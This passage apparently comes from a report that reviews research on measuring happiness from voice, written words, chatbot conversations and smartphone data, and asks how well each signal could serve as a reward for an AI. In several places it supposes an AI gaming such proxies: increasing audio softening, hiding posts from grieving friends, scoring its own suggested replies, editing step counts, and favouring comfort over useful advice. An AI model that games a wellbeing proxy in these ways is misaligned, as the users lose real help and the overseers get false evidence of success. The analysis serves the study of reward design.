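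### Accuracy against listeners and against speakers

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested the same model against both kinds of label in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*. They trained it on podcasts that listeners had rated, then applied it to recordings of about two minutes of unacted speech. The speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. The scores below are concordance correlations, which equal 1 when two sets of ratings match exactly and are close to 0 when they are unrelated.

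| Comparison | Activation | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Software and listeners | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Software and speakers | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Listeners and speakers | −0.18 | 0.35 |

The software could tell fairly well how excited someone sounded to listeners, but its estimates were almost unrelated to how excited the speakers felt. Better software might not help much, since human listeners were no better at judging how excited the speakers felt and only slightly better at judging how positive or negative they felt. Part of the gap between listeners' and speakers' ratings may arise because listeners rated clips of about 12 seconds, while speakers gave one rating for the whole recording.

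The software appears much more accurate when tested on actors. When El-Tawil and colleagues tested the podcast-trained model on acted conversations, its score against the actors' own ratings was 0.53 for activation and 0.42 for valence. These actors rated themselves after watching their recordings, so they may have judged their feelings partly by how they looked and sounded. Further training on the acted conversations cut the model's valence score on the unacted recordings from 0.26 to 0.04. A model that used transcripts instead of sound did not get worse after the same extra training, so the drop seems to come from how actors use their voices.

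The software did best when people talked about something that mattered to them. A language model working from transcripts scored 0.8 for valence on the most personally significant recordings and close to zero on the least significant ones. The same model also decided which recordings were significant, so human judges should repeat this test before anyone relies on it.

*Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 12,285 recordings made outside the laboratory. The speakers were 934 American students, with an average age of about 19, who in 2018 answered short questions about their feelings several times a day and then recorded themselves describing their situation, thoughts and feelings. Predictions from pitch, loudness, rhythm and voice quality had a correlation of only 0.15 with how content the students reported feeling, and 0.11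 with how energetic. For sadness, the model gave almost everyone the same prediction, so the researchers could not calculate a correlation.

Predictions from the students' words did better, at 0.36 for contentment. A neural network that processed the audio directly reached 0.32, but such networks also pick up some of what people say, so its score doesn't reflect tone alone. The comparison favors words, because the instructions asked students to talk about their feelings. Different phones and microphones may also have distorted the sound. Even so, with a correlation of 0.15, an AI that used tone to choose among the 100 evenings in the earlier example would gain only about 0.4 standard deviations on average.

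Koch and colleagues tested their models on people who weren't in the training data, which is hard because some people naturally have low or quiet voices. Comparing each person's voice with how they usually sound may work better. *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students* (Li, Maddala and colleagues, 2026) followed 289 students who recorded voice journals and chose emojis to describe their mood. On days when students chose more negative emojis, they spoke more quietly and at a lower pitch than usual. For each standard deviation that pitch rose, the odds of a worse mood rating fell by about 20%.

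The link is real, but an odds ratio doesn't measure how often software would be right about a particular day. The negative emojis included "tired", so some of the quiet voices may have come from students who were sleepy rather than unhappy. The acoustic measures did not predict loneliness or how accepted students felt by their friends. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the app.

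### Drugs and illness

Alcohol usually slows speech and often raises its pitch, though drinkers vary considerably. Stimulants tend to make people talk more, and sedatives can make speech slow and slurred. Research on alcohol and speech has mostly been about detecting drunkenness, so it offers little evidence on whether a drinker's mood changes along with their voice. An optimizer's designers would need studies that record mood and voice several times over an evening, because alcohol can lift mood at first and lower it later.

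Illness can also change a person's voice without changing their mood. Parkinson's disease often leaves people with a quiet, flat voice. Software that had learned to associate such speech with sadness could rate a contented patient as miserable every day, and an AI relying on those ratings might try to cheer the patient up unnecessarily.

### Softening an angry caller's voice

The simplest way to make a voice sound happier is to process the sound after it has left the speaker, which requires no change in what the speaker feels. One tool adjusts recorded speech to imitate the effect of smiling. In *Even violins can cry*, 60 listeners rated speech processed this way as nearly two standard deviations more positive than the same speech processed to sound less smiling.

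A commercial product now does something similar on live calls. SoftBank (2024), a Japanese telecommunications company, announced that it was developing software to protect call-center staff from abusive customers, with help from researchers at the University of Tokyo. SoftBank (2026) began selling the product, SoftVoice, on 2 February 2026. Starting in October 2026, Japan is due to require employers to protect staff from customer harassment.

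SoftVoice analyzes features such as pitch and intensity, then makes an aggressive tone calmer before the sound reaches the operator, without changing the words. Operators can switch it on with a single click, according to GovTech's *How might an ‘emotion-canceling’ AI help call center workers?* TNN Support's *Softbank plans to cancel out angry customer voices using AI*, which draws on a report in the *Asahi Shimbun*, adds that the training data consisted of more than 10,000 voice samples recorded by performers. Software trained this way might handle shouting better than cold, controlled anger.

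In SoftBank's own tests, SoftVoice lowered an index of how angry callers sounded by more than 30%, without measurably worsening call quality or the time operators took. The company concludes that the software can reduce operators' stress, but its announcement includes no measurements of it. The idea is plausible, since being shouted at is unpleasant, but an operator who can't hear how upset a customer is might respond less carefully.

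The software softens only what the operator hears, so the caller is as angry as before. If a call center used an AI to keep customers happy and measured their happiness from the softened audio, the AI could earn its reward by increasing the softening. Measuring the original audio would prevent this, so the failure is one of the easier ones to avoid, provided someone notices where in the system happiness is measured.

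SoftVoice might still calm callers indirectly if operators who feel less threatened are more patient with them. It can also play automated warnings during abusive or very long calls, which could calm some callers and infuriate others. A call center could test the overall effect on callers by randomly switching the software on for half its calls and asking customers afterwards how they felt.

### Scoring an agent's tone

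Other call-center software tries to get agents to speak differently. Cogito, which grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a tool that analyzes calls as they happen and prompts agents to, for example, slow down, sound more energetic or show more empathy. An agent who follows the prompt really does sound warmer, so the software measures the sound correctly.

A model trained on listeners' ratings suits an employer who wants to know how agents sound to customers, because customers are listeners too. The score becomes misleading when a manager treats it as a measure of the agents' own wellbeing. Research on emotional labor suggests that an agent who sounds cheerful all day may be exhausted by the pretense.

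Monitoring may add to the strain. Studies of electronic monitoring at work have tended to find slightly more stress among monitored staff, but they cover many kinds of monitoring, from keystroke counts to cameras, so they are weak evidence about tone prompts. The effect probably depends on how a company uses the scores. A private reminder to slow down might help a nervous new agent through a difficult call, whereas a score that affects her pay gives her a reason to keep acting. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work would apply to software that inferred agents' emotions, but not to software that inferred their customers' emotions.

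### Hearing oneself sound happier

In one experiment, altering how people heard their own voices changed their mood. *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers’ emotional states* (Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) had people read a story aloud for about 12 minutes while hearing themselves through headphones. Between the second and seventh minutes, software gradually made their voices sound happier, sadder or more afraid. For example, it raised the pitch to suggest happiness and added a tremble to suggest fear. The altered voice reached their ears after only 15 milliseconds, a delay too short for most people to notice.

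About 100 people took part, according to The World's *new research reveals how our own voice influences our moods* (2016). They filled in the same mood questionnaire before and after reading the story. The researchers did not tell them that the two tasks belonged to the same experiment, which made it harder to guess which answer the researchers wanted. Only 14% detected the change to their voice.

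Aucouturier and colleagues found that people who heard themselves sounding happy reported significantly more positive moods than a control group, and that those who heard themselves sounding sad reported sadder moods. They also found changes in skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with excitement. They argue that people judge their own emotions partly by how they sound, the same way they judge other people's.

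The experiment and SoftVoice both process sound, but they send it to different people.

```
SoftVoice:        caller  ---> software ---> operator
the experiment:   speaker ---> software ---> same speaker
```

SoftVoice can't affect callers in this way because they never hear the softened version. In the experiment, speakers used the altered sound to judge how they felt, so changing it could change the feeling.

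*Vocal signals only impact speakers' own emotions when they are self-attributed* (Goupil, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) partly replicated the result. Three of the four researchers had worked on the original study. The team asked 48 people to talk through 36 imagined situations, such as receiving good or bad news, and rate how they would feel in each. The software raised the speaker's pitch by half a semitone and brightened the sound, lowered the pitch and darkened the sound, or left the voice alone. It switched between the three settings every four situations, which made the changes easier to notice.

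The happy voice made no reliable difference to ratings across the whole group. But it made ratings more positive among the 31 people who didn't notice the changes, with an effect size of 0.51. That figure reflects how consistent the shift was from person to person. The shift was small, only 0.16 of the normal spread in a person's own ratings. The 17 people who did notice showed no reliable effect. The sad voice did not lower ratings overall, although it made people more negative about pleasant situations.

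These results are weaker evidence than a full replication would be. Participants rated imagined feelings rather than their current mood, and the researchers couldn't randomly decide who would notice. People who noticed may have differed in other ways, such as paying closer attention to the task.

A happiness optimizer that listened to speakers' unprocessed voices through the microphone might also have missed the benefit. Among the 31 people who didn't notice the change, speakers lowered their natural pitch on average in response to the happy version, as if to correct for it. Their ratings became more positive, even though a lower pitch usually goes with feeling worse. The speakers who clearly corrected their pitch showed no lift in their ratings, so the two changes came from different people.

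Goupil and colleagues suggest that altered voices might one day help treat post-traumatic stress disorder or anxiety before surgery. But the effect seems to depend on people believing that the voice is their own, so a therapist who explained the treatment might weaken it. An agent who follows a prompt to sound cheerful on the phone hears her own voice, but she knows why it sounds happy. Copying a smile improves mood slightly even when people know they are posing, so a deliberately cheerful voice might do the same, at least during the call.

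## Emotion read from written words

Software can give people's posts, messages and diaries a sentiment score, which measures how positive the text sounds. An AI that measured happiness this way would receive reward when its users wrote more positively. Text has an advantage over a heartbeat or a smile because people can write down how they feel and why. But they choose their words for a reader, and an AI that chats with them or drafts their messages can influence those words directly.

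### How software scores a message

The older method counts words. The program psychologists use most, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), contains lists of positive and negative words and calculates what share of a text's words come from each list. LabMT, another word-based method, uses people's ratings of about 10,000 common English words on a scale from sad to happy.

Word counting ignores context. *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier* (Warren, 2019) gives the example "it was pretty terrible", which the program LIWC can misread because its list of positive words includes "pretty". If LIWC also counts "terrible" as negative, the two words cancel out and an unhappy message looks neutral.

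```
message:         it was pretty terrible
positive words:  pretty      1 of 4 = 25%
negative words:  terrible    1 of 4 = 25%
difference:      0
```

Newer software uses a language model to score the message as a whole. One such program estimates the probability that a message is negative, neutral or positive, assigns these outcomes 0, 5 and 10 points, and averages the points weighted by probability. If it gave "it was pretty terrible" probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, the score would be 0.6 out of 10.

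In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked this program on 68 messages that students had sent to chatbots. Its scores agreed with human ratings about as well as two human raters agreed with each other (0.82 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). So a language model can mostly avoid the mistake with "pretty". But the raters were also judging the text, and Ye and colleagues treat the score as a measure of language rather than of the writer's emotional state.

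### Facebook's happiness index

Facebook made an early attempt to measure a whole country's mood from text. Kramer (2010), in *An unobtrusive behavioral model of "gross national happiness"*, analyzed emotion words from about 100 million users. His index was the standardized difference between their use of positive and negative words each day. It followed a weekly cycle and rose on national holidays. Kramer also reported that people's word use varied with their life satisfaction.

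The holiday peaks may partly reflect greetings. In *Gross National Happiness Index on Facebook*, a post on a think tank's blog, Harbin wondered whether Thanksgiving scored higher than Christmas because people write "Happy Thanksgiving" but "Merry Christmas". That explanation depends on whether the index also counted "merry". Either way, a greeting is weak evidence of mood, since someone can wish friends a happy holiday while spending it alone.

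*Can Well-Being be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates?* (Wang, Kosinski and colleagues, 2014) compared the index with a life-satisfaction questionnaire that an average of 34 Facebook users completed each day for a year. The correlation was negative and not significant. People were also more satisfied in periods when status updates contained more negative words. The researchers concluded that the index was not a valid measure of mood or wellbeing.

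This test seems too weak to support that conclusion. An average based on 34 people will typically be off by about 0.17 standard deviations by chance, and a country's life satisfaction probably changes much less than that from day to day. Monthly averages are more accurate, but a year has only 12 of them. Life satisfaction is also a judgment of life overall, so it may not follow a weekly cycle even if mood does. A better test would compare the words and feelings of the same people.

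### Comparing people's words with their feelings

*Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) compared emotion words with felt emotion for 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users, and found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2. In the earlier example of 100 evenings, an AI that chose the evening with the most positive posts would raise wellbeing by between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation.

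In *Do Facebook Status Updates Reflect Subjective Well-Being?*, Liu, Tov and colleagues found no correlation between users' positive expressions on Facebook and their life satisfaction, which conflicts with Kramer's claim.

These studies compare different people, but an AI trying to cheer someone up needs to know when that person's mood changes. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...*, examined such changes in four experience-sampling studies of young adults. The 311 participants reported how they felt during the day, and the researchers counted the emotion words in their Facebook posts. The reports and the word counts did not predict each other.

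Simulations by Kross and colleagues suggest that more data wouldn't solve the problem. With enough observations, the link between words and feelings became statistically significant, but in three of six models it was in the wrong direction. Ratings by people who read the posts consistently predicted how the writers felt, so the posts did contain information about feelings that word counting missed.

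The audience also influences what people post. *Once More with Feeling*, a study of millions of Facebook posts, found that people with larger and more diverse friend networks shared fewer emotions. Two equally happy people could therefore get different scores because their networks differ.

Counting words works no better in everyday conversation, which has a less public audience. For *The Language of Well-Being*, Sun and colleagues (2020) had 185 American students wear a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every few minutes. Four times a day, the students reported their emotions over the past hour. The researchers matched 1,579 of these reports with transcripts from about the same time, which averaged 177 words.

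Positive words had no link with positive emotion. The standardized effect, which can be read much like a correlation, was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.05). Research assistants who listened to the recordings did much better, with an effect of 0.37, but they could hear tone of voice as well as words.

The number of words students spoke predicted their mood better than how many of those words were positive. Students felt better when they talked more, with an effect of 0.20. This may be because they enjoyed the company, or because people talk more when they are already in a good mood. Sun and colleagues also found that students tended to feel worse when they used words such as "minus" and "number", probably because they were doing mathematics. An AI rewarded for reducing students' use of such words could do so by keeping them from their homework.

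Negative words may be more useful than positive ones. In one of the earlier studies that Sun and colleagues summarize, which looked at 201 Facebook users, those with more anxiety, depression and stress used more negative words, while positive words had no link with any of the three. A count of negative words could help an app notice that someone needs support. The count would be riskier as a target, because an AI could lower it by discouraging people from talking about their problems.

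### When happier language comes from less happy places

Word counting can get a difference in wellbeing backwards. Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, compared more than a billion tweets with 1.73 million answers to a Gallup survey. Across 1,208 US counties, life satisfaction had a correlation of −0.21 with LIWC's positive words and −0.27 with LabMT's scores, so counties whose tweets scored as happier were, on average, less satisfied.

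Three common words, "lol", "love" and "good", caused much of the error. They made up about a quarter of all the positive words LIWC counted, and people used them more in counties with lower incomes and wellbeing. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that words like "lol" often express irony, flirting or sympathy rather than happiness. When they removed the three words, LIWC's correlation with happiness rose from −0.13 to 0.13. Some negative words caused the opposite error. People wrote "frustrating" and "embarrassing" more often in happier counties, perhaps because Twitter users there were older and better educated.

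An AI that used LIWC's positive-word score to decide which counties needed help would tend to send it to richer ones, because counties with higher income and education tended to score lower. The correlation between the score and an index of income and education was −0.40.

Machine learning did much better. Jaidka and colleagues trained a model to predict the survey results from each county's language, and its predictions correlated with them at 0.51 to 0.64. Training on older data reduced accuracy only slightly. But part of this success came from detecting wealth, because most of the links between language and wellbeing shrank considerably after adjusting for income and education. That might not matter to a government that only wants to find unhappy places. But people in prosperous counties talk more about their professions, and getting everyone else to do the same wouldn't make them richer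 or happier.

The advantage of trained models was also smaller for individuals. Among 2,321 Facebook users who answered the same survey questions, use of LIWC's positive words correlated with wellbeing at 0.04, and the correlations for the trained models were all below 0.25. Words did somewhat better in the student recordings described earlier, where people had been asked to talk about their feelings.

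Researchers have also started to test these methods on text written by AI. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) reports that software could recover scores on three psychological scales from text generated by nine language models. The patterns the software relied on carried over only partly to free-form diaries and authentic clinical speech. Emotions may be unusually easy to detect in generated text, as they are in acted speech.

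### Changing what people write

A system that runs a social network can change its users' words by changing what they read. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook spent one week hiding some of the positive posts from one group of users' news feeds and some of the negative posts from another's. The first group used slightly fewer positive words, and the second used slightly fewer negative ones.

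The researchers described this as emotional contagion, but they didn't ask anyone how they felt. The users may have caught the mood of their friends' posts, or they may have just matched the tone. Since emotion words track feelings so poorly on Facebook, the experiment is weak evidence about mood. A happiness optimizer that counted words would receive its reward in either case. It could increase that reward by hiding posts from friends who were ill or grieving, and its users would then be less likely to offer help.

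Suggested replies are a more direct method. Many messaging apps offer short, often cheerful responses that a user can send with one tap. Jess Hohenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that such suggestions made people's messages more positive. A person who taps "Sounds great!" may be delighted or just in a hurry. Software chose the wording, so the message reveals less about the sender than one they wrote themselves.

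An AI that suggested replies and measured happiness from the resulting messages would partly be scoring its own writing. Its designers could exclude any message that began as a suggestion, much as a call center that softens audio could measure the original. This would work less well if people began imitating the suggestions in messages they typed themselves. The suggestions could also do some good, such as by making a tense exchange friendlier, but researchers would have to ask people about their mood to find out.

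### Chatbots trained on users' reactions

Natasha Jaques, whose sketching program learned from viewers' faces, has also helped train chatbots on what people type. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots, then trained new chatbots on this data. The reward rose when a user's messages were positive, when the user typed more or chatted longer, and when a message contained laughter, which the software detected by counting each "ha". The reward also rose when the chatbot asked questions.

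The simplest training method produced a chatbot that asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum number of words, with little regard for whether they made sense. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot's way of writing. In simplified form, the new chatbot maximized

```
reward / c  -  distance from the original chatbot
```

where a larger c makes the penalty matter more. Chatbots trained this way wrote more sensible sentences and became more polite, cheerful and supportive.

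The users rated these chatbots higher than the ones trained without the penalty, though still below 3 out of 7 for quality. Training increased the reward, but people did not rate the conversations any higher in quality than those with the original chatbot. The chatbot with the highest reward also wasn't the one with the best ratings, and Jaques and colleagues concluded that the reward was an imperfect substitute for people's judgments.

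Politeness is one likely reason. In a conversation the researchers published, the chatbot trained without the penalty produced a stream of broken phrases, including "you are so good", and the user replied "thanks, i appreciate that." Scored by sentiment, this reply would count as a success. People often thank a chatbot for being kind, so it can get positive replies without helping.

The study still gives some support to sentiment as a reward. When the researchers trained chatbots on one signal at a time, the one rewarded for users' sentiment had the highest overall rating, ahead of the one trained on explicit upvotes and downvotes. But the margins of error overlap, and people rarely voted, so the chatbot trained on votes had little to learn from. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), a follow-up with sentiment and laughter among its rewards, improved on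 earlier training methods in tests with 80 users. Both studies judged success by how people rated the chatbot. A good rating may mean that someone enjoyed the conversation, but it isn't evidence that they felt better the next day.

### Rewards from a simulated user

A chatbot can also learn from a simulated user. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, in which one language model plays a user who needs support and another learns to comfort them. The simulated user has a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, it updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and explains the change. The conversation lasts up to ten turns, and the final score, divided by 100, is the reward.

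Training raised a small model's average score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the scores of the best commercial systems in the comparison. It also cut the share of conversations that ended with the simulated user in a very bad mood from 76% to 9%.

The same language model played the user in both training and testing by default, so the chatbot may have partly learned what worked on that particular simulation. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a more reserved version that was harder to persuade, its score fell to 59.6. In ordinary small talk, its score improved from 37.8 to 62.1. These are still large gains, so the chatbot learned more than what works on one simulated user, but how much it would help a real person is uncertain.

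The chatbot also began to use much more praise and empathy, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues see this as a move away from shallow solutions toward genuine empathy. They point out that the chatbot didn't raise its score just by writing longer replies, and that its advice went from lowering the simulated user's mood to improving it.

The reward would favor comfort over advice even if the advice were better for the person. Someone who is afraid of losing their job might feel better after ten turns of sympathy, and worse after being told to check their savings and update their résumé. The advice could leave them much better off a month later, but the simulation ends before then, so the chatbot never receives a reward for the savings or a new job.

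Earlier research found that the emotion score correlated with a questionnaire about relationship quality and with ratings of empathy. That supports using it to measure how understood someone would feel during a conversation. Using it to measure lasting wellbeing would require following real users for weeks or months.

### Asking users as well as scoring their messages

In 2025 Anthropic analyzed conversations in which people sought emotional support from its chatbot Claude, and compared the sentiment of their messages at the start and end. The company warned that the comparison measured only what people expressed in a single conversation, so it could not show a lasting emotional benefit.

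A change in sentiment score during a conversation is hard to interpret because people usually begin by describing a problem and end by saying thank you. The score would rise even if they felt the same throughout. Researchers can check for this by asking people how they feel before and after the conversation.

Ye and colleagues did both in a 30-day trial with 45 Chinese university students, 42 of whom finished. All practiced mindfulness skills from dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to control their emotions. One group used web pages, another also had a general-purpose chatbot, and a third had a chatbot designed to guide them through the exercises. Before and after each session, students chose one of five emojis to describe their mood. The researchers converted the emojis to a scale from 0 to 10, the same range as the sentiment score.

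| Average change during a session | Therapy-based chatbot | General chatbot | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of messages | +4.28 | +1.59 | 0.02 |
| Self-reported mood | +0.61 | +0.14 | 0.23 |

The therapy-based chatbot was clearly better on sentiment. Students' own reports of their mood also favored it, but by less than half a point, which could easily be due to chance. The trial doesn't prove that sentiment and self-reported mood diverge, because with groups of 14 and 13 students, it had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a real difference in mood of the size it found.

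The gap between the two measures is still large, and part of it may come from how the conversations were structured. Students typically sent seven messages in a session with the therapy-based chatbot, compared with three with the other, so they had more time to move on from whatever was bothering them. An exercise might also end with a positive statement because the chatbot asked for one.

After 30 days, the three groups did not differ significantly on questionnaires about mindfulness and difficulty managing emotions. On average, students in every group reported less difficulty with their emotions, including those who had used only the web pages. An AI that chose among these tools by sentiment would have picked the therapy-based chatbot with some confidence, although the questionnaire results gave little reason to prefer it.

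OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used a similar approach on a larger scale in 2025. In their randomized trial, about 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and answered questions about loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot. The researchers assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. This design can test whether talking to ChatGPT affects loneliness differently from typing to it, but not whether people would have been less lonely without ChatGPT, because everyone in the trial used it.

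Participants also decided how much to use ChatGPT beyond a daily minimum. If heavy users were lonelier, the chatbot might have replaced time with friends, or lonely people might have had more reason to talk to it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign the amount of use as well, and include a group that didn't use a chatbot.

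## Mood inferred from smartphone use

Digital phenotyping means inferring a person's mental state from data their phone collects in ordinary use. The phone can log where they go, how often they call their friends and whether they are still looking at the screen at three in the morning. The user doesn't have to wear a sensor, face a camera or answer questions. Researchers expect the method to work because people who feel low often go out less, see fewer people and lose their daily routine.

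Most studies look for symptoms of depression and compare the phone data with a questionnaire about the past week or two. Depression is related to experienced wellbeing, but someone can be free of depression and still spend most of the day bored. Even a perfect depression detector would therefore be a crude source of reward for a happiness optimizer.

### What the phone records

| Feature | What the software calculates | Another reason it might change |
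|---|---|---|
| Places visited | How evenly someone divides their time between locations | A new delivery job |
| Regularity | How closely their movements repeat every 24 hours | Changing shifts |
| Time at home | Share of time at the place where they usually spend the night | Flu, or a new baby |
| Calls | How many, how long and with how many people | A switch to a video app |
| Typing | Speed and corrections, without the words | A cracked screen |
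| Screen time | How often and how long the screen is on | A long train journey |

Raw location data are only coordinates and times, so software has to turn them into places. In *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior*, Saeb, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used an app that recorded each phone's position every five minutes. They ignored readings taken while the phone was moving faster than a kilometre an hour, then grouped the rest into places with a radius of up to 500 metres. They defined home as, roughly, the place where the phone was between midnight and six in the morning.

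This rule worked for the participants, none of whom worked nights. If a nurse worked nights, the software could label the hospital as her home and count the days she spent asleep in her own bed as time away from home.

Some features roughly indicate whether someone has company. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, counted the Bluetooth devices near each phone. The count rises when other people are around, whether at a party or on a packed commuter train.

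### Location entropy

Location entropy measures how evenly a person spreads their time over different places. If p is the share of time at each place and ln is the natural logarithm, the formula is

```
entropy = -(p1 × ln p1 + p2 × ln p2 + ...)

90% at home, 10% at work:   -(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.33
25% at each of four places: -(4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25)          = 1.39
```

The second result is the highest possible score for four places. A person who never leaves home scores zero.

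The formula doesn't include what the places are or why the person is there. A delivery driver who stops at dozens of addresses can score high on a miserable day, as can someone without a home who sleeps somewhere different every night. A contented novelist who works at home scores close to zero.

Saeb and colleagues also used normalized entropy, which divides entropy by its maximum for the number of places a person visits. This makes people with different numbers of places easier to compare. Someone who splits their time equally between home and work scores 1, the maximum. If they start spending half an hour a day in a park, taken equally from the other two, their score falls to about 0.71, because they now have three places and hardly use one of them. A system that maximized normalized entropy would therefore have a reason to discourage the park visits.

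### Early results

MoodScope (LiKamWa, Liu and colleagues, 2013) was one of the first systems to infer mood from phone use. The researchers recruited 32 iPhone users in China and the United States and asked them to rate their mood four times a day for two months. The software logged calls, texts, emails, apps, websites and locations. It counted how often people contacted each other but did not analyze what they wrote. It estimated each person's average mood for the day on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within half a point.

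| Method | Accurate estimates of daily pleasure |
|---|---|
| Model trained on the same user | 93% |
| Always guess that user's average mood | 73% |
| Recent moods only, no phone data | 70% |
| Model trained on other users | 66% |

The model trained on other people's data did worse than guessing the same value every time. That guess was hard to beat because most people's moods didn't vary much. Participants chose "neutral" or "pleased" in 78% of their entries and one of the two unhappy options in about 10%. A model could therefore miss most of the bad days, which matter most, and still look accurate.

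The 93% accuracy may be too high. The software chose from 128 features with only about 60 days of data per person, so some features would have matched a person's mood by chance. LiKamWa and colleagues tested each model on single days left out of its training. But most features covered three days of phone use, so the test day shared data with neighboring days, and mood often carries over from one day to the next. Training the model on the first month and testing it on the second would have been safer.

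Training a model for one person also takes a long time. After ten days, a model that used only the new user's data was accurate 40% of the time. A model that started from other people's data was accurate 72% of the time, about the same as guessing the average.

In a smaller study, Saeb and colleagues found strong links between phone data and depression. They recruited 40 American adults through Craigslist, gave them a depression questionnaire and tracked their phones for two weeks. People with more severe symptoms had less regular movements (a correlation of −0.63), divided their time less evenly among locations (lower "normalized entropy", −0.58) and used their phones more (0.54). A model using only normalized entropy distinguished people with at least mild symptoms from the rest with 86.5% accuracy.

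Only 18 people provided enough location data for that analysis, nine with symptoms and nine without. With so few people, a correlation of −0.63 is compatible with a true value from about −0.85 to −0.23. The researchers also tested ten features and acknowledge that they did not correct for the higher chance of a false positive.

The location result held up in another small group. *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity* (Saeb, Lattie and colleagues, 2016) studied 48 students for ten weeks and found correlations between −0.43 and −0.46 for movement features and symptom severity. The review *Correlations Between Objective Behavioral Features Collected From Mobile and Wearable Devices* (2018) found that people with more depressive symptoms tended to spend more time at home and have more screen time.

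These links are much stronger than those researchers found for cortisol or heart-rate variability. If they held for everyone, phone data would be one of the better markers of wellbeing. But the research has often relied on small groups. The 31 studies in *A Systematic Review of Location Data for Depression Prediction* (2023) ranged from fewer than 30 participants to more than 200.

### New people and new years

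In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) used the same app and methods on two very different groups: 57 students at a single American university and 5,262 users of a mood-tracking app across all fifty states.

They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen depressed person a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who isn't depressed, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUC for location data was 0.82 among the students and 0.57 among the app users. If the scores follow bell curves and half of the people are depressed, these correspond to correlations of about 0.54 and 0.12. By the rule from the first section, the share of an apparent gain that is real would fall from 29% to less than 2%.

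In the large group, age, gender and other personal details predicted depression slightly better (0.59) than two weeks of data on everywhere its members had been. Step counts predicted it even less well (0.54), which matters because health apps turn steps into a goal more often than any other feature.

Students on one campus have similar timetables, so a student who stays in their room may well be missing something. An older person at home might be working, looking after children or ill in bed. Müller and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy by training separate models for groups of more similar people, such as young adults in cities. This didn't help, as the average AUC for these groups was 0.52.

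The pandemic may have exaggerated the contrast. The student data come from the spring of 2020, when many campuses closed, whereas the app users' data stop in February of that year. Students who moved home or lost their routine might have been unhappier than usual and easier to identify from their phone data. That would make the students' 0.82 unusually high, though the app users' 0.57 would still be poor.

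Xu and colleagues tested whether models trained on data from one year work in another. Each spring from 2018 to 2021, they tracked undergraduates at one American university for ten weeks, collecting data on 497 people in total. They tried 18 methods of detecting at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. They scored each method by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for people with symptoms and for people without them, so guessing scores 0.50.

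The best model scored 0.691 when it trained on the earlier part of each student's data and predicted the later part. The same model scored 0.502 when it trained on three years of data and predicted the fourth. No method scored above 0.547 on an unseen year. The top score was slightly higher, at 0.573, when models followed the same students into a different year.

The models may have done well at first because they identified individual people. In a separate test, software given 50 days of someone's data could pick that person out of 705 records, one for each student in each year, 46% of the time. A model that can identify a phone's owner can predict that a student who was depressed in April will still be depressed in May, without detecting any change in mood. This would be useless to an optimizer, which has to measure whether its actions made a difference.

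Students also took about half as many steps in the two pandemic years, so a model from 2019 could have wrongly classified many of them as depressed during a lockdown. All four years of data came from one university, and differences between places would probably add to such errors. Phone habits also change quickly. Participants in the 2015 study by Saeb and colleagues used the phones that carried the app for an average of 41 minutes a day, while a more recent American group averaged more than five hours.

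Newer research still has some of these weaknesses. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study of only 16 people and reports repeated problems with gaps in location data. In one study of people with schizophrenia, features of the data collection, such as how much movement data the phone had captured, predicted later symptoms. These features could help a clinic notice when a patient is struggling, but they would make no sense as a target for an AI, which could improve the forecast by reminding people to charge their phones rather than by making them happier.

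### More movement without a better mood

A phone counts steps by detecting a repeated rhythm in the readings from its motion sensor, whether or not a person produced it. Shops sell small motorized cradles that rock a phone until it has counted thousands of steps, and people use them to earn rewards from insurers or climb the rankings on social apps. The cradle raises the step count without changing anything else about the owner's day, so there is no reason to expect their mood to change.

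The people who buy these devices want the reward and know they haven't walked. An AI system that controlled the phone's software wouldn't need a cradle, because it could edit the step count.

Sending people out more often is better, because they actually go out. Saeb and colleagues hoped that phones would one day detect withdrawal and encourage activities that are pleasant or sociable, or that give a sense of achievement. A system that only saw location data couldn't tell those activities from any other trip. It might learn that reminders about errands get people moving more reliably than suggestions to visit a friend, and fill their week with errands. It might also keep prompting someone with flu to go out. To find out whether the prompts helped, its designers would have to send them at random times and ask people afterwards how they felt.

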